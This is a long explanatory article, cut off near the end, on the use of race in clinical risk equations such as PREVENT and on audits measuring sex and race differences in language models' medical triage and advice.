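From 2013, American doctors used the pooled cohort equations to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The inputs included age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, diabetes and race, which could be white, Black or other. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT, which leaves out race and adds kidney function. Doctors can also enter blood sugar, protein in the urine and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation.

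In March 2026, a national guideline adopted PREVENT for decisions about statins. In the Undark opinion article *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen welcomes the end of a prompt that asked doctors to enter "Black, White, or other?" and argues that removing race made the science more accurate.

PREVENT is more accurate overall than the old equations. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared them on 298,276 patients and found that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial group, while PREVENT was close to correct. This doesn't show that removing race caused the improvement, because the two were also built from different data. The old equations came from about 25,000 people, many of whom had joined studies decades ago, and PREVENT came from more than three million people with more recent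 records. In an earlier study of 11,638 adults, described in HealthDay's *Risk Prediction Equations for Atherosclerotic CVD Perform Similarly by Race* (2024), varying the use of race in the old equations barely changed their ability to rank patients by risk.

The new guideline also lowered the risk threshold for recommending a statin from 7.5% to 5%, because PREVENT gives lower estimates. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined effect on 6,098 people followed for about ten years. The share with a statin recommendation fell from 55.2% to 50.4% overall, but from 65.2% to 55.1% among Black participants. It changed by one percentage point or less among Hispanic and Chinese participants.

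PREVENT predicted Black participants' risk well. In each risk category, they had between 0.94 and 1.11 times as many heart attacks and strokes as it predicted. The fall of ten percentage points may therefore not be a loss of care, because the old equations had probably recommended statins to some Black patients who were unlikely to benefit. However, the same participants had contributed data to PREVENT, which may make it look more accurate than it is, and many began taking statins during the study, which would have prevented some heart attacks.

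The guideline also added new reasons to prescribe statins, such as kidney disease and a high 30-year risk. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the guideline raised the eligible share of American adults aged 30 to 79 from 39.8% to 54.3%. Black adults made up 16.3% of the 1.6 million people who lost eligibility (roughly 260,000) and 8.9% of the 12.9 million who gained it (roughly 1.1 million), although the survey included few people who lost eligibility. The rest of the guideline thus seems to have more than offset the effect of the new equation.

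### Where PREVENT still gets Black patients' risk wrong

PREVENT predicts risk less accurately for younger Black adults. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 161,202 members of a Californian health system who were in their thirties. For Black members, the predicted risk of heart disease, stroke or heart failure was 0.54 times the observed risk. For the other groups, the ratio was between 0.96 and 1.07. Adding neighbourhood deprivation, an optional input meant partly to capture social causes of disease, did not improve the predictions.

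Few of these errors would change a decision based on ten-year risk, because only 1.4% of the Black members fell ill within ten years. But the guideline also uses 30-year risk for younger adults, and an equation that underestimates their risk could delay treatment that would benefit them later.

Other large studies found that PREVENT underestimated Black patients' risk. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) discusses a study of 2.5 million US veterans and another of 406,230 patients at Duke University's hospitals. In the Duke data, adding race and social factors made little difference, so putting race back into the equations may not correct the underestimate.

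Harris and colleagues suggest that the error arises partly because PREVENT treats all deaths from other causes alike, although the mix of cancer, overdoses and injuries varies between populations. They have not tested this directly. They say the effect should be small in young patients, so it probably doesn't explain the large gap among Californians in their thirties.

A single race variable would also be too coarse to correct some errors. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* groups, predicted risk was 1.18 times observed risk for Asian adults overall, but 1.39 times for Korean adults and 1.06 times for Filipino adults. A correction based on the Asian average would leave predicted risk too high for Korean adults and make it too low for Filipino adults.

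### How often does race change a decision?

Removing race from an equation can make it less accurate but barely change the care patients receive. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much race-aware models improve decisions about heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. It uses data from a national health survey and a lung screening trial, and assumes that existing race-aware models are accurate.

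The race-unaware versions calculated each person's risk several times, changing only the race, and averaged the results, weighting each race by its share among people with the same other risk factors. These versions underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Predictions for white people changed little, because white people make up most of the population and so carry most of the weight in the average.

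The next step was to put a value on each decision. Treating or screening someone who has the disease, or will get it, brings a benefit of 1. Every treatment or screening also has a cost *c*, which includes money, time and side effects. Doing nothing counts as 0. For a person whose risk is *r*, the expected value of acting is therefore:

*r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × (−c) = r − c*

Acting is worthwhile when *r* is greater than *c*, so a guideline's threshold implies a value for *c*. If doctors should prescribe statins above a risk of 7.5%, the downside of taking a statin must be 0.075 on this scale. At exactly 7.5%, the patient neither gains nor loses on average by taking one.

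Suppose that patients get a statin if their estimated risk is at least 7.5%. If a race-unaware model estimates a patient's risk at 7% when it is actually 8.5%, the patient doesn't get a statin, and the loss is 0.085 − 0.075, or 0.01. If the model estimates another patient's risk at 15% when it is actually 20%, the error is larger but causes no loss, because the patient gets a statin either way.

| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
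|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statins | Preventive drugs | CT screening |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
| People with the same recommendation from both models | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-unaware model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

For heart disease, using race has the same benefit as treating two more cases per 10,000 people with no downside. It changes the recommendation for about 2% of people, so the average gain for each of them is about 0.01 of a case, which means their risk is typically only about a percentage point from the threshold for treatment. The gains were larger for some minorities, but at most 17 cases per 10,000 people in any group.

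Rationing changes the result because the cutoff then depends on how many people can be treated, not on who would benefit. Suppose there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12%, about a quarter of all patients. A patient with a true risk of 13% and a race-unaware estimate of 11% would lose 0.13 − 0.075, or 0.055, over five times as much as the patient with a risk of 8.5%. In this scenario, Coots and colleagues found that using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the net benefit for Black patients, which was 533 per 10,000 under the race-unaware model. Some lower-risk patients in other groups would no longer receive statins.

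Adding or removing race deserves more scrutiny in algorithms that allocate organs or places in care programmes than in those that guide statin prescriptions, because organs and places are often scarce and statins are not.

These figures depend on several simplifications. If the race-aware models are wrong, for example because doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group, using race could make decisions worse. Developers of a new race-unaware model can include other information that partly replaces race, as PREVENT's developers did, so the benefit of using race may be smaller than the table suggests. But even a gain of two per 10,000 people is equivalent to 10,000 cases among 50 million adults.

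The framework also does not count harms from using race itself, such as stigma or the false impression that racial differences are biological. Someone who thinks these harms are serious could reasonably give up a gain of two per 10,000 to avoid them, but giving up a gain of 80 per 10,000 would be harder to justify.

### When leaving out race causes more missed disease

Khor and colleagues used the records of 4,230 patients in California to build models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return within three years of surgery. Doctors could use such a model to decide who needs intensive follow-up, a decision in which missing a recurrence is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The table compares a model without race to one with it, when both flag patients with a predicted risk of at least 5%.

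| | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

The model for predicting cancer recurrence missed more recurrences in every minority group when it did not use race. Cancer came back more often in these groups, so the model underestimated the risk for some of their members. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

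The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the difference between 8.3% and 7.0% is roughly one person. Including race also raised the false alarm rate among Black patients by ten percentage points. On a measure that weighs recurrences found against unnecessary follow-up, the model with race did better for Asian and Hispanic patients but worse for Black and white patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely scored higher than using either model.

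Using race in more detail, by training a separate model for each group, did not help much. The rates of missed recurrences became more equal, but the models ranked patients less accurately, probably because the smaller groups provided too little data.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, found another reason to include race, based on data quality rather than biology. Models of colorectal cancer risk use family history, which can be less complete for Black patients because their relatives may have had less access to diagnosis or their doctors may not have asked about it. Among 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of white participants reported a family history of the disease, although Black participants developed it more often. A reported family history raised the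 odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but did not raise them for Black participants.

A blank entry for family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient. A model that doesn't use race can't adjust for this difference, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. When Zink and colleagues let the model treat family history differently by race, Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model ranked Black participants only slightly more accurately, with an AUC of 0.611 instead of 0.608, so the main improvement was in calibration. Better family histories would address the cause, but they wouldn't come in time for patients who need screening now.

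### The case for each side

The best reason to remove race is that it is a proxy that can be badly wrong for an individual. A Black patient with little muscle got the same 16% increase in eGFR as a Black bodybuilder. Adjusting for race can also treat the effects of past deprivation as healthy, as may have happened with lung function. Where doctors can measure the relevant quantity directly, as with cystatin C, they have little reason to keep using race.

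The best reason to keep race in an algorithm is that patients with the same risk should get the same care, whatever caused the risk. If racism or poverty has made Black patients more likely to fall ill, a model that leaves out race may underestimate how much care they need. Leaving race out also doesn't guarantee fairness. The score that used cost as a proxy for illness left race out and was still unfair.

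Both arguments depend on what the algorithm predicts and what doctors do with the result. In the United States, Black women are less likely than white women to get breast cancer, so a race-aware model that accurately predicts who will get it could give Black women lower priority, even though their death rate from the disease is 40% higher.

In 2024 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reviewed the evidence and concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race from algorithms depend on the clinical context. An expert panel also warned against removing it without checking the effects on accuracy and fairness. The agency asked researchers to rely less on simulations and to observe what happens to patients when an algorithm changes. Nearly all the effects on care described here are still estimates from old records, surveys or hypothetical cases, except for the credited waiting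 time for kidney transplants.

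## Do language models give women and men different medical advice?

Researchers can see how a risk equation uses sex or race by reading its formula. Language models have no such formula, so researchers rely on paired tests, which compare a model's advice for women and men with the same symptoms. In several of these tests, models gave women less urgent advice than men. Other models showed no clear bias or a slight bias against men, and the results varied with the complaint and the patient's age.

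*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias found some. This count makes the evidence on medical advice look more uniform than it is, because it includes studies of other tasks. One study, for example, found that a model used more words for assertiveness and independence in recommendation letters for men than in letters for women. That is little evidence of whether a model would take a woman's chest pain less seriously.

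### An audit of emergency triage

Young and Matthews wrote 9,368 short case descriptions from real emergency visits. Each gave the patient's first name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medication. The hospital data contain no names, so they invented first names that fitted the patient's gender and race. They then wrote a second version of each case with the gender reversed and a new first name from the same racial group, except for 22 cases, such as prostate complaints, where a reversal would make no sense. Five models assigned an ESI level to each of the 18,714 descriptions.

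The flip rate ran from 9.9% to 43.8%. The table splits the changes by direction, using the ratios that Young and Matthews report.

| Model | Level changed | Level changed after blinding | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 2.15 |
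| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 0.92 |

The third column shows how often each model changed its answer in a blinded test, for which Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". The two versions of a case should then be identical, so any changes are ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often in this test as when the patient's gender differed, or more often. The comparison is rough because removing the age may have made the models less consistent, but it suggests that Nemotron's 43.8% mostly reflects inconsistency between runs rather than sensitivity to gender. Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as more than chance, but they had measured the variation between identical runs only for Gemini.

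Random variation should affect women and men equally, so the direction of the changes is more informative. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as it rated the man as less urgent, and this difference disappeared when the texts were identical. Gemini showed a smaller difference in the same direction. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the confidence intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no difference. Nemotron rated the man as less urgent slightly more often.

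A ratio can exaggerate or hide the number of patients affected. The gap between the two directions is 1.7 percentage points for Gemini and 1.8 for Nemotron, although Gemini's ratio of 1.34 looks more serious than Nemotron's 0.92. DeepSeek's gap is 4.4 points. Young and Matthews describe their results as much larger than those of a French study of over 150,000 emergency admissions, in which a model gave less severe scores about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. If that figure is in percentage points, the results are fairly similar.

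The tendency to rate the woman as less urgent was strongest for chest pain, where a delay can be most harmful. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest-pain cases and the man in 10. For Gemini, the ratio was 4.8 to 1. The ratios for psychiatric complaints were only 1.45 and 1.20, although Young and Matthews had expected an equally large gap there.

The results also varied with age. Gemini showed no disadvantage for women under 45 (a ratio of 0.91), but its ratio rose to 2.13 for patients aged 65 or older. DeepSeek's ratio was highest, at 2.90, for patients aged 45 to 64. Young and Matthews contrast this with American hospital data in which the gap in deaths after a heart attack was widest among younger patients, and women under 50 died more than twice as often as men of the same age. Deaths in hospital and urgency on arrival are different measures, but the contrast is a reason to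 doubt that the models simply copy the pattern of unequal care in hospitals.

The models underestimated how urgent the sickest patients of both sexes were, so the man's rating was sometimes wrong too. Nurses had put 16.8% of the cases in the sample at level 1, the most urgent, but Gemini put only 1.6% there.

### The patient's name and the word "woman"

Young and Matthews had changed the name and the gender together, so they ran further tests to separate their effects. When they changed only the gender, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 1.57 times as often as the man. When they changed only the name, to another from the same gender and racial group, the ratio was 1.02. DeepSeek's tendency to rate women as less urgent therefore came from the stated gender, and a matching name seems to have strengthened it.

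For Gemini, changing the gender alone produced no lean (1.00), and changing the name alone produced a slight one in the other direction (0.82). Young and Matthews conclude that Gemini's bias arises only when name and gender change together. A simpler possible explanation is that they switched to a different online service for these extra tests. Between 18% and 19% of answers changed whether they altered the gender, altered the name or removed both, so the switch may have caused many of those changes and hidden a small lean. DeepSeek ran on the same service throughout, so its results are easier to trust.

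### Blinding, fairness instructions and step-by-step reasoning

The blinded test also showed how well blinding might work as a remedy. Blinding guarantees that a model can't treat the two versions of a case differently because of gender, but it removes information that a nurse would use. Young and Matthews measured the models' agreement with the nurses' levels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Blinding lowered Gemini's agreement only from 0.60 to 0.58, but it lowered DeepSeek's from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron's from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of this loss probably came from removing age, which matters in triage.

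The researchers also removed the name and gender while keeping the age, and DeepSeek's ratio fell to 1.25 rather than 1.00. They compared each blinded answer with the answer to the original case, which still stated the gender, so the remaining lean may come from the original answers. The result therefore doesn't show that the patient's age carried the rest of the bias, as the researchers concluded.

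A second remedy was to tell the models to judge only clinical severity and ignore demographics. This helped Gemini, whose ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy. DeepSeek, which had the largest bias, barely changed (2.15 to 2.12). GPT-4.1-Nano became much worse. Its flip rate rose from 9.9% to 38.1%, and its answers became biased against men by about 4 percentage points, nearly as much as DeepSeek's had been against women.

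The third was to ask for step-by-step reasoning, which lowered agreement with the nurses for all five models. Gemini put 93% of cases at the most urgent level, which treats women and men alike but doesn't help decide whom to see first. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.35, but its flip rate rose to 57.5%, so the gap between the two directions grew from about 4 percentage points to almost 9. Young and Matthews tested only one general instruction to reason in steps and didn't test models trained specifically for reasoning, so a better prompt or a newer model might do better.

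### Can disease frequency justify different advice?

In Wong's headache experiment, the models advised the 25-year-old man to go to the emergency room far more often than the 25-year-old woman. They tended to attribute the woman's headache to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, which is much more common in young women, so the difference could be defended as reflecting true disease frequencies.

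A difference in the probability of disease does not always justify different advice. Suppose, hypothetically, that in a city with equal numbers of young women and men, a tumour causes these symptoms in 10 women and 10 men a year, and the hypertension causes them in 70 women and 10 men. A man with the symptoms then has a 50% chance of having a tumour, and a woman has a 12.5% chance. A model would therefore be right to consider a tumour less likely in the woman. But if a 5% chance justifies an emergency scan, both should have one. A model that sent only the men for scans would miss half of the patients with tumours.

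Differences in how common a disease is in women and men can justify ranking diagnoses differently, but they justify different advice only if the woman's risk falls below the level at which a doctor would act. Wong replies that the symptoms need urgent assessment either way, so models should judge urgency separately from the most likely cause. Wong is persuasive about the need for speed, but doesn't settle whether it requires an emergency room or a specialist appointment the next day. The models could choose only between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

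The answers also don't follow disease frequency closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised the 38-year-old woman to go to the emergency room in every run, although she was still of childbearing age and it diagnosed the hypertension in 87% of runs. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a mass or tumour in only a third of the 25-year-old man's runs but advised the emergency room in two-thirds, so a possible tumour can't explain all of his referrals. When the patient was 38 and Wong left out the gender, both models always advised the emergency room.

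The experiment tested only one set of symptoms. The 30 runs of the same prompt show how consistently a model answers that prompt, not how it would handle other complaints. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas in a conversation they could have asked about weight or medication, which might have mattered more than gender. Wong's abstract reports *p* < 0.001 for all three models at age 25, but the paper's table gives 0.011 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

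Tsintsiper and colleagues removed every reference to sex from 50 medical cases and asked four models to guess each patient's sex. GPT-4o-mini guessed female in 70% of runs and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 36%. All four models always guessed female for psychiatry cases and male for cardiology cases. Depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women, so the researchers argue that a model reflecting true frequencies would sometimes have guessed male. They conclude that the models reproduce stereotypes.

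The argument is flawed because if two-thirds of patients with a condition are women, the best single guess is always "female", so a perfect guesser would also choose "female" 100% of the time. The cases covered 44 specialties, with only one or two cases in each. When the researchers let the models decline to answer, GPT-4o-mini always declined, and the others declined in 58% to 84% of runs.

The lists of likely diagnoses are closer to medical advice, and they differed between the male and female versions in most pairs. Part of that difference was probably chance, because the overlap between GPT-4o-mini's lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the researchers raised the model's randomness setting. The study did not assess whether either sex got the worse list.

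### Are clinicians more consistent than models?

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that swapping or removing a patient's gender affected language models more than it affected medical students. They compared four models with 36 students on 800 clinical texts, some of which had the patient's gender changed in these ways. For each text, the models and students said whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, and needed a test or referral.

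The study's measure, mutual information, doesn't fully support this. It captures how well the answer to one version of a question predicts the answer to the other. A model that always said no would score zero even though its answer never changed, and so would a model that answered at random. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low even if gender had no effect.

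In a follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a clearer measure. They recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience. Three of them read each original case, and their majority answer counted as correct. The table shows how often individual physicians and five models gave that answer when asked whether the patient needed a visit.

| | Original case | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
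|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

Three of the models lost far more accuracy than the physicians. The physicians' score on the original cases is slightly inflated because their own answers determined what counted as correct, but that can't explain falls of 14 or 23 percentage points.

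However, this instability does not mean that women get worse advice. Removing the gender reduced performance about as much as swapping it. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself, because GPT-4o rewrote the cases and the study had no control in which GPT-4o rewrote a case without changing the gender or tone.

Most gaps in accuracy between cases originally about women and those originally about men were not significant. The exception was MedGemma, which gave less accurate advice about visits for the cases originally about women. This gap remained after the genders were swapped, so it seems to come from something else in the cases and not from the stated gender.

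The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. For patients of either sex, the more common result of their bad advice might be a needless appointment or test.

### Symptom checkers and heart attacks

Patients also use commercial symptom checkers, which may combine a language model with other software. *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers* (Khan and Paasche-Orlow, 2026) tested three of them with invented patients called John and Jane, both in their forties. Two of the four cases described a possible heart attack. One had classic chest pressure, and the other had fatigue, jaw ache, back pain, nausea and breathlessness, a pattern more often associated with women. The table shows how each checker rated a heart attack or, for Docus, acute coronary syndrome.

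| | John, chest pressure | Jane, chest pressure | John, no chest pressure | Jane, no chest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabel | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Ada | 1st (5 in 10) | 1st (4 in 10) | 3rd (6 in 100) | 5th (3 in 100) |
| Docus | High | High | High | Moderate |

Isabel's results disadvantaged Jane in one case and John in the other. Ada and Docus gave Jane the lower estimate in the case without chest pressure, even though it fitted the pattern associated with women. Docus also described immediate medical attention as "crucial" for John, but prompt evaluation as "important" for Jane. It explained that such symptoms occur "especially in males" in John's case and "especially in women" in Jane's. Both claims can't be true, so a plausible explanation from a checker is poor evidence that its estimate is sound.

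Differences in ranking did not always change the advice. In the case without chest pressure, Ada ranked hyperventilation first for both patients and told both to seek urgent care.

Khan and Paasche-Orlow always tested John first and entered each case only once per patient, so their results can't show which differences would recur. They rightly present the results as a reason for larger tests, not as proof of systematic bias. They also say that the decision to send someone to hospital should depend on that person's absolute risk, not on whether the condition is more common in the other sex, and this applies to the headache case too.

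### Bias in summaries and in the model's own role

Language models can also affect care when they summarize case notes, as they do for social care staff in some places, because a summary that plays down a person's needs could lead to less support. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* found no gender differences in summaries by Llama 3, but clear differences in those by Google's Gemma. Gemma's summaries mentioned physical and mental health more often for men and described men's problems more bluntly. For example, a man might be described as "disabled" or "unable to do this", and a woman as someone who "has health needs" or "requires assistance".

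If staff allocate care according to how severe the needs sound, this difference in wording would put women at a disadvantage. The harm is plausible because how information is presented to care workers affects their decisions, but the study measured the wording of summaries, not the care that followed. A care provider could avoid the problem by choosing another model, since Llama 3 did the same task without the difference.

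The gender that users assign to the model is less directly relevant to this question. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) gave six models the role of a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender, and asked each model to diagnose 117 cases from a medical journal's quiz. Each model's diagnoses were consistent across the three roles in more than 90% of cases. This figure slightly overstates the stability, because three wrong answers counted as consistent even if they differed.

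The models were less consistent when asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the same answer in all three roles in only 59% of cases, compared with over 90% for GPT-4.1. LLaMA rated gender relevant more often as a male doctor than as a female one. Its answers were also sometimes illogical. With no gender assigned to the model, it rated the patient's gender relevant in 40% of infectious disease cases but necessary in 60%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a "male" model might dismiss a woman's chest pain as stress, but this example is hypothetical. Because the diagnoses were so stable, the assigned role probably matters less than the choice of model.

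### From a changed answer to a patient's health

None of these experiments followed a patient who received a model's advice. Young and Matthews compared the models' urgency levels with actual hospital admissions, but nurses had triaged those patients years earlier. Whether a less urgent rating would have delayed a woman's treatment depends on how busy the department was and whether a nurse would have overruled the model. A nurse also sees what the written cases left out, such as how hard a patient is breathing and whether she can walk.

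For people at home, the effect depends on what they do after reading the answer. Khan and Paasche-Orlow did not test whether a woman who reads that seeing a doctor is "important" goes as quickly as a man who reads that it is "crucial".

Paired tests also miss one possible source of harm because they keep the wording the same. If women and men tend to describe the same illness differently, a model could give identical answers to identical texts and still give one group worse advice. Testing for this requires real descriptions from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed.

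Most of the models in these experiments were small, cheap or already old when tested, so stronger ones may behave differently. Young and Matthews call for a trial in a working emergency department that compares triage with and without a language model.

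## Do language models recommend different care for patients of different races?

Several large tests found that language models recommend slightly more urgent care when the text describes a patient as Black. Human triage staff have often rated Black patients as less urgent. Other studies found that models recommended fewer scans for minority patients or responded to them with less empathy, and some found no difference.

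### Debunked claims and early audits

Researchers first worried that models would repeat false medical beliefs about race. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude with nine questions, each asked five times, and two doctors checked every answer. All four models repeated some discredited ideas, though not in every run. When asked how to calculate kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes used the old adjustment for race, even if the question didn't mention race. All four falsely said that skin thickness differs between Black and white people. But all four correctly said that white people do not have larger brains, and GPT-4 said in every run that pain thresholds do not differ by race.

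The researchers also objected to answers that gave Black people a lower normal lung capacity (10% to 15% lower in one GPT-4 answer). That example is less clear-cut because researchers still disagree about whether lung equations should account for race.

In 2024 Travis Zack and colleagues published a broader audit of GPT-4. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups than for patients of European descent. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* that GPT-4 also produced too few Hispanic and Asian patients when asked to invent teaching cases. The older GPT-3.5 sometimes made up a history to suit the patient's race. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* gives the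 example of a safari trip in South Africa, which GPT-3.5 attributed to Black male patients.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The physician Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, ran a much larger test, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes the design. The researchers gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 different patient backgrounds, varying race, income, housing, sexual orientation and other characteristics while keeping the medical details the same. Nine models then made recommendations about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, producing more than 1.7 million outputs.

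The researchers compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with each model's answer to a version of the case that gave no patient background. The models more often steered patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for high-income patients, and often recommended only basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the main differences remained after correcting for the large number of comparisons, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported their size.

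The models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the LGBTQIA+ label, because a model that recommends too many assessments for everyone would also exceed the clinical need.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives a more direct comparison across 500 cases and 23 groups. The models recommended a mental health assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or patients with no stated background. In one case, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended the assessment only when the text mentioned the patient's sexual orientation or gender identity. The word "heterosexual"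 had this effect too, so the models seem to have reacted partly to the mention of sexuality itself.

An unneeded mental health assessment may do little harm after a back strain, but it is more worrying for a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can be a sign of a torn aorta. Most of the models added an assessment to this case when the patient was described as Black or homeless, or given certain other labels, although two doctors saw no clinical reason for one. The suggestion could lead a busy team to mistake the pain for anxiety.

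GPT-4o withdrew 24 of 40 such recommendations when the researchers challenged them. This is weak evidence that a follow-up question fixes the problem, because models can also abandon correct answers when challenged, and the researchers did not test for that.

### Separating race from housing and income

In the earlier version, the researchers also pooled the nine models' answers and estimated the effect of each label. The table shows the statistically significant effects for race, housing and income.

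| Label | Urgency | Amount of testing | Hospital admission | Mental health assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Higher | – | Higher | – |
| Homeless | Higher | – | Higher | Higher |
| High income | – | Higher | – | – |
| Low income | – | Lower | – | – |

Race had only a small effect on urgency. For the groups with a significant increase, including Black and homeless patients, the share of cases rated urgent rose by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers analysed each model separately, only two of the nine showed a significant difference in urgency for any group. Homelessness had a much larger effect on mental health recommendations, which rose by 41%.

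Income mainly affected testing. A model might therefore rate a Black patient with a low income as more urgent but recommend fewer tests. The researchers did not try such combinations in this version, so it is unclear whether the effects simply add up.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 emergency cases of dizziness, repeating every version ten times, and combined some patient labels, such as Black and homeless. The models recommended mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients than for patients with no stated background, and 9.1 points less often for Black homeless patients. The confidence intervals overlap, so most of the reduction for Black homeless patients probably came from homelessness, and race may have added nothing.

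The result for income was also reversed in the dizziness study. Models recommended brain scans 4 percentage points more often for low-income patients, whereas the *Nature Medicine* study had found less testing for them. The direction of a label's effect may therefore depend on the complaint or the models tested. The differences in the dizziness study were smaller when the cases contained clearer diagnostic information, which suggests that models rely more on a patient's background when they have less medical information.

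### Do teams of models cancel out the difference?

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before settling on an answer, on the theory that a group corrects its members' mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this discussion also removes racial differences in the answers. They took 120 real cases from the Boston emergency data that Young and Matthews used and varied one word, describing "a 47-year-old male", for example, as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian.

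Five copies of each model first answered independently, and the researchers took the middle answer. The table compares the triage levels for the Black and white versions.

| Model | Level changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.6% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 6.5% | 1.7% |
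| Mistral Small 3.1 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 1.8% |

The consistent direction is good evidence that the stated race had an effect. But the 1,440 comparisons for each model repeat the same 120 cases, so they provide less evidence than 1,440 separate patients would. The researchers also ran all the models on their own machines to protect the patient data, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

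The five copies then exchanged answers over two rounds, and a final step combined their decisions into one. Wang and colleagues tried four arrangements:

- every copy saw the answers of all the others
- each copy saw only its two neighbours in a ring
- each copy saw only the previous one in a chain
- one copy acted as a hub for the other four.

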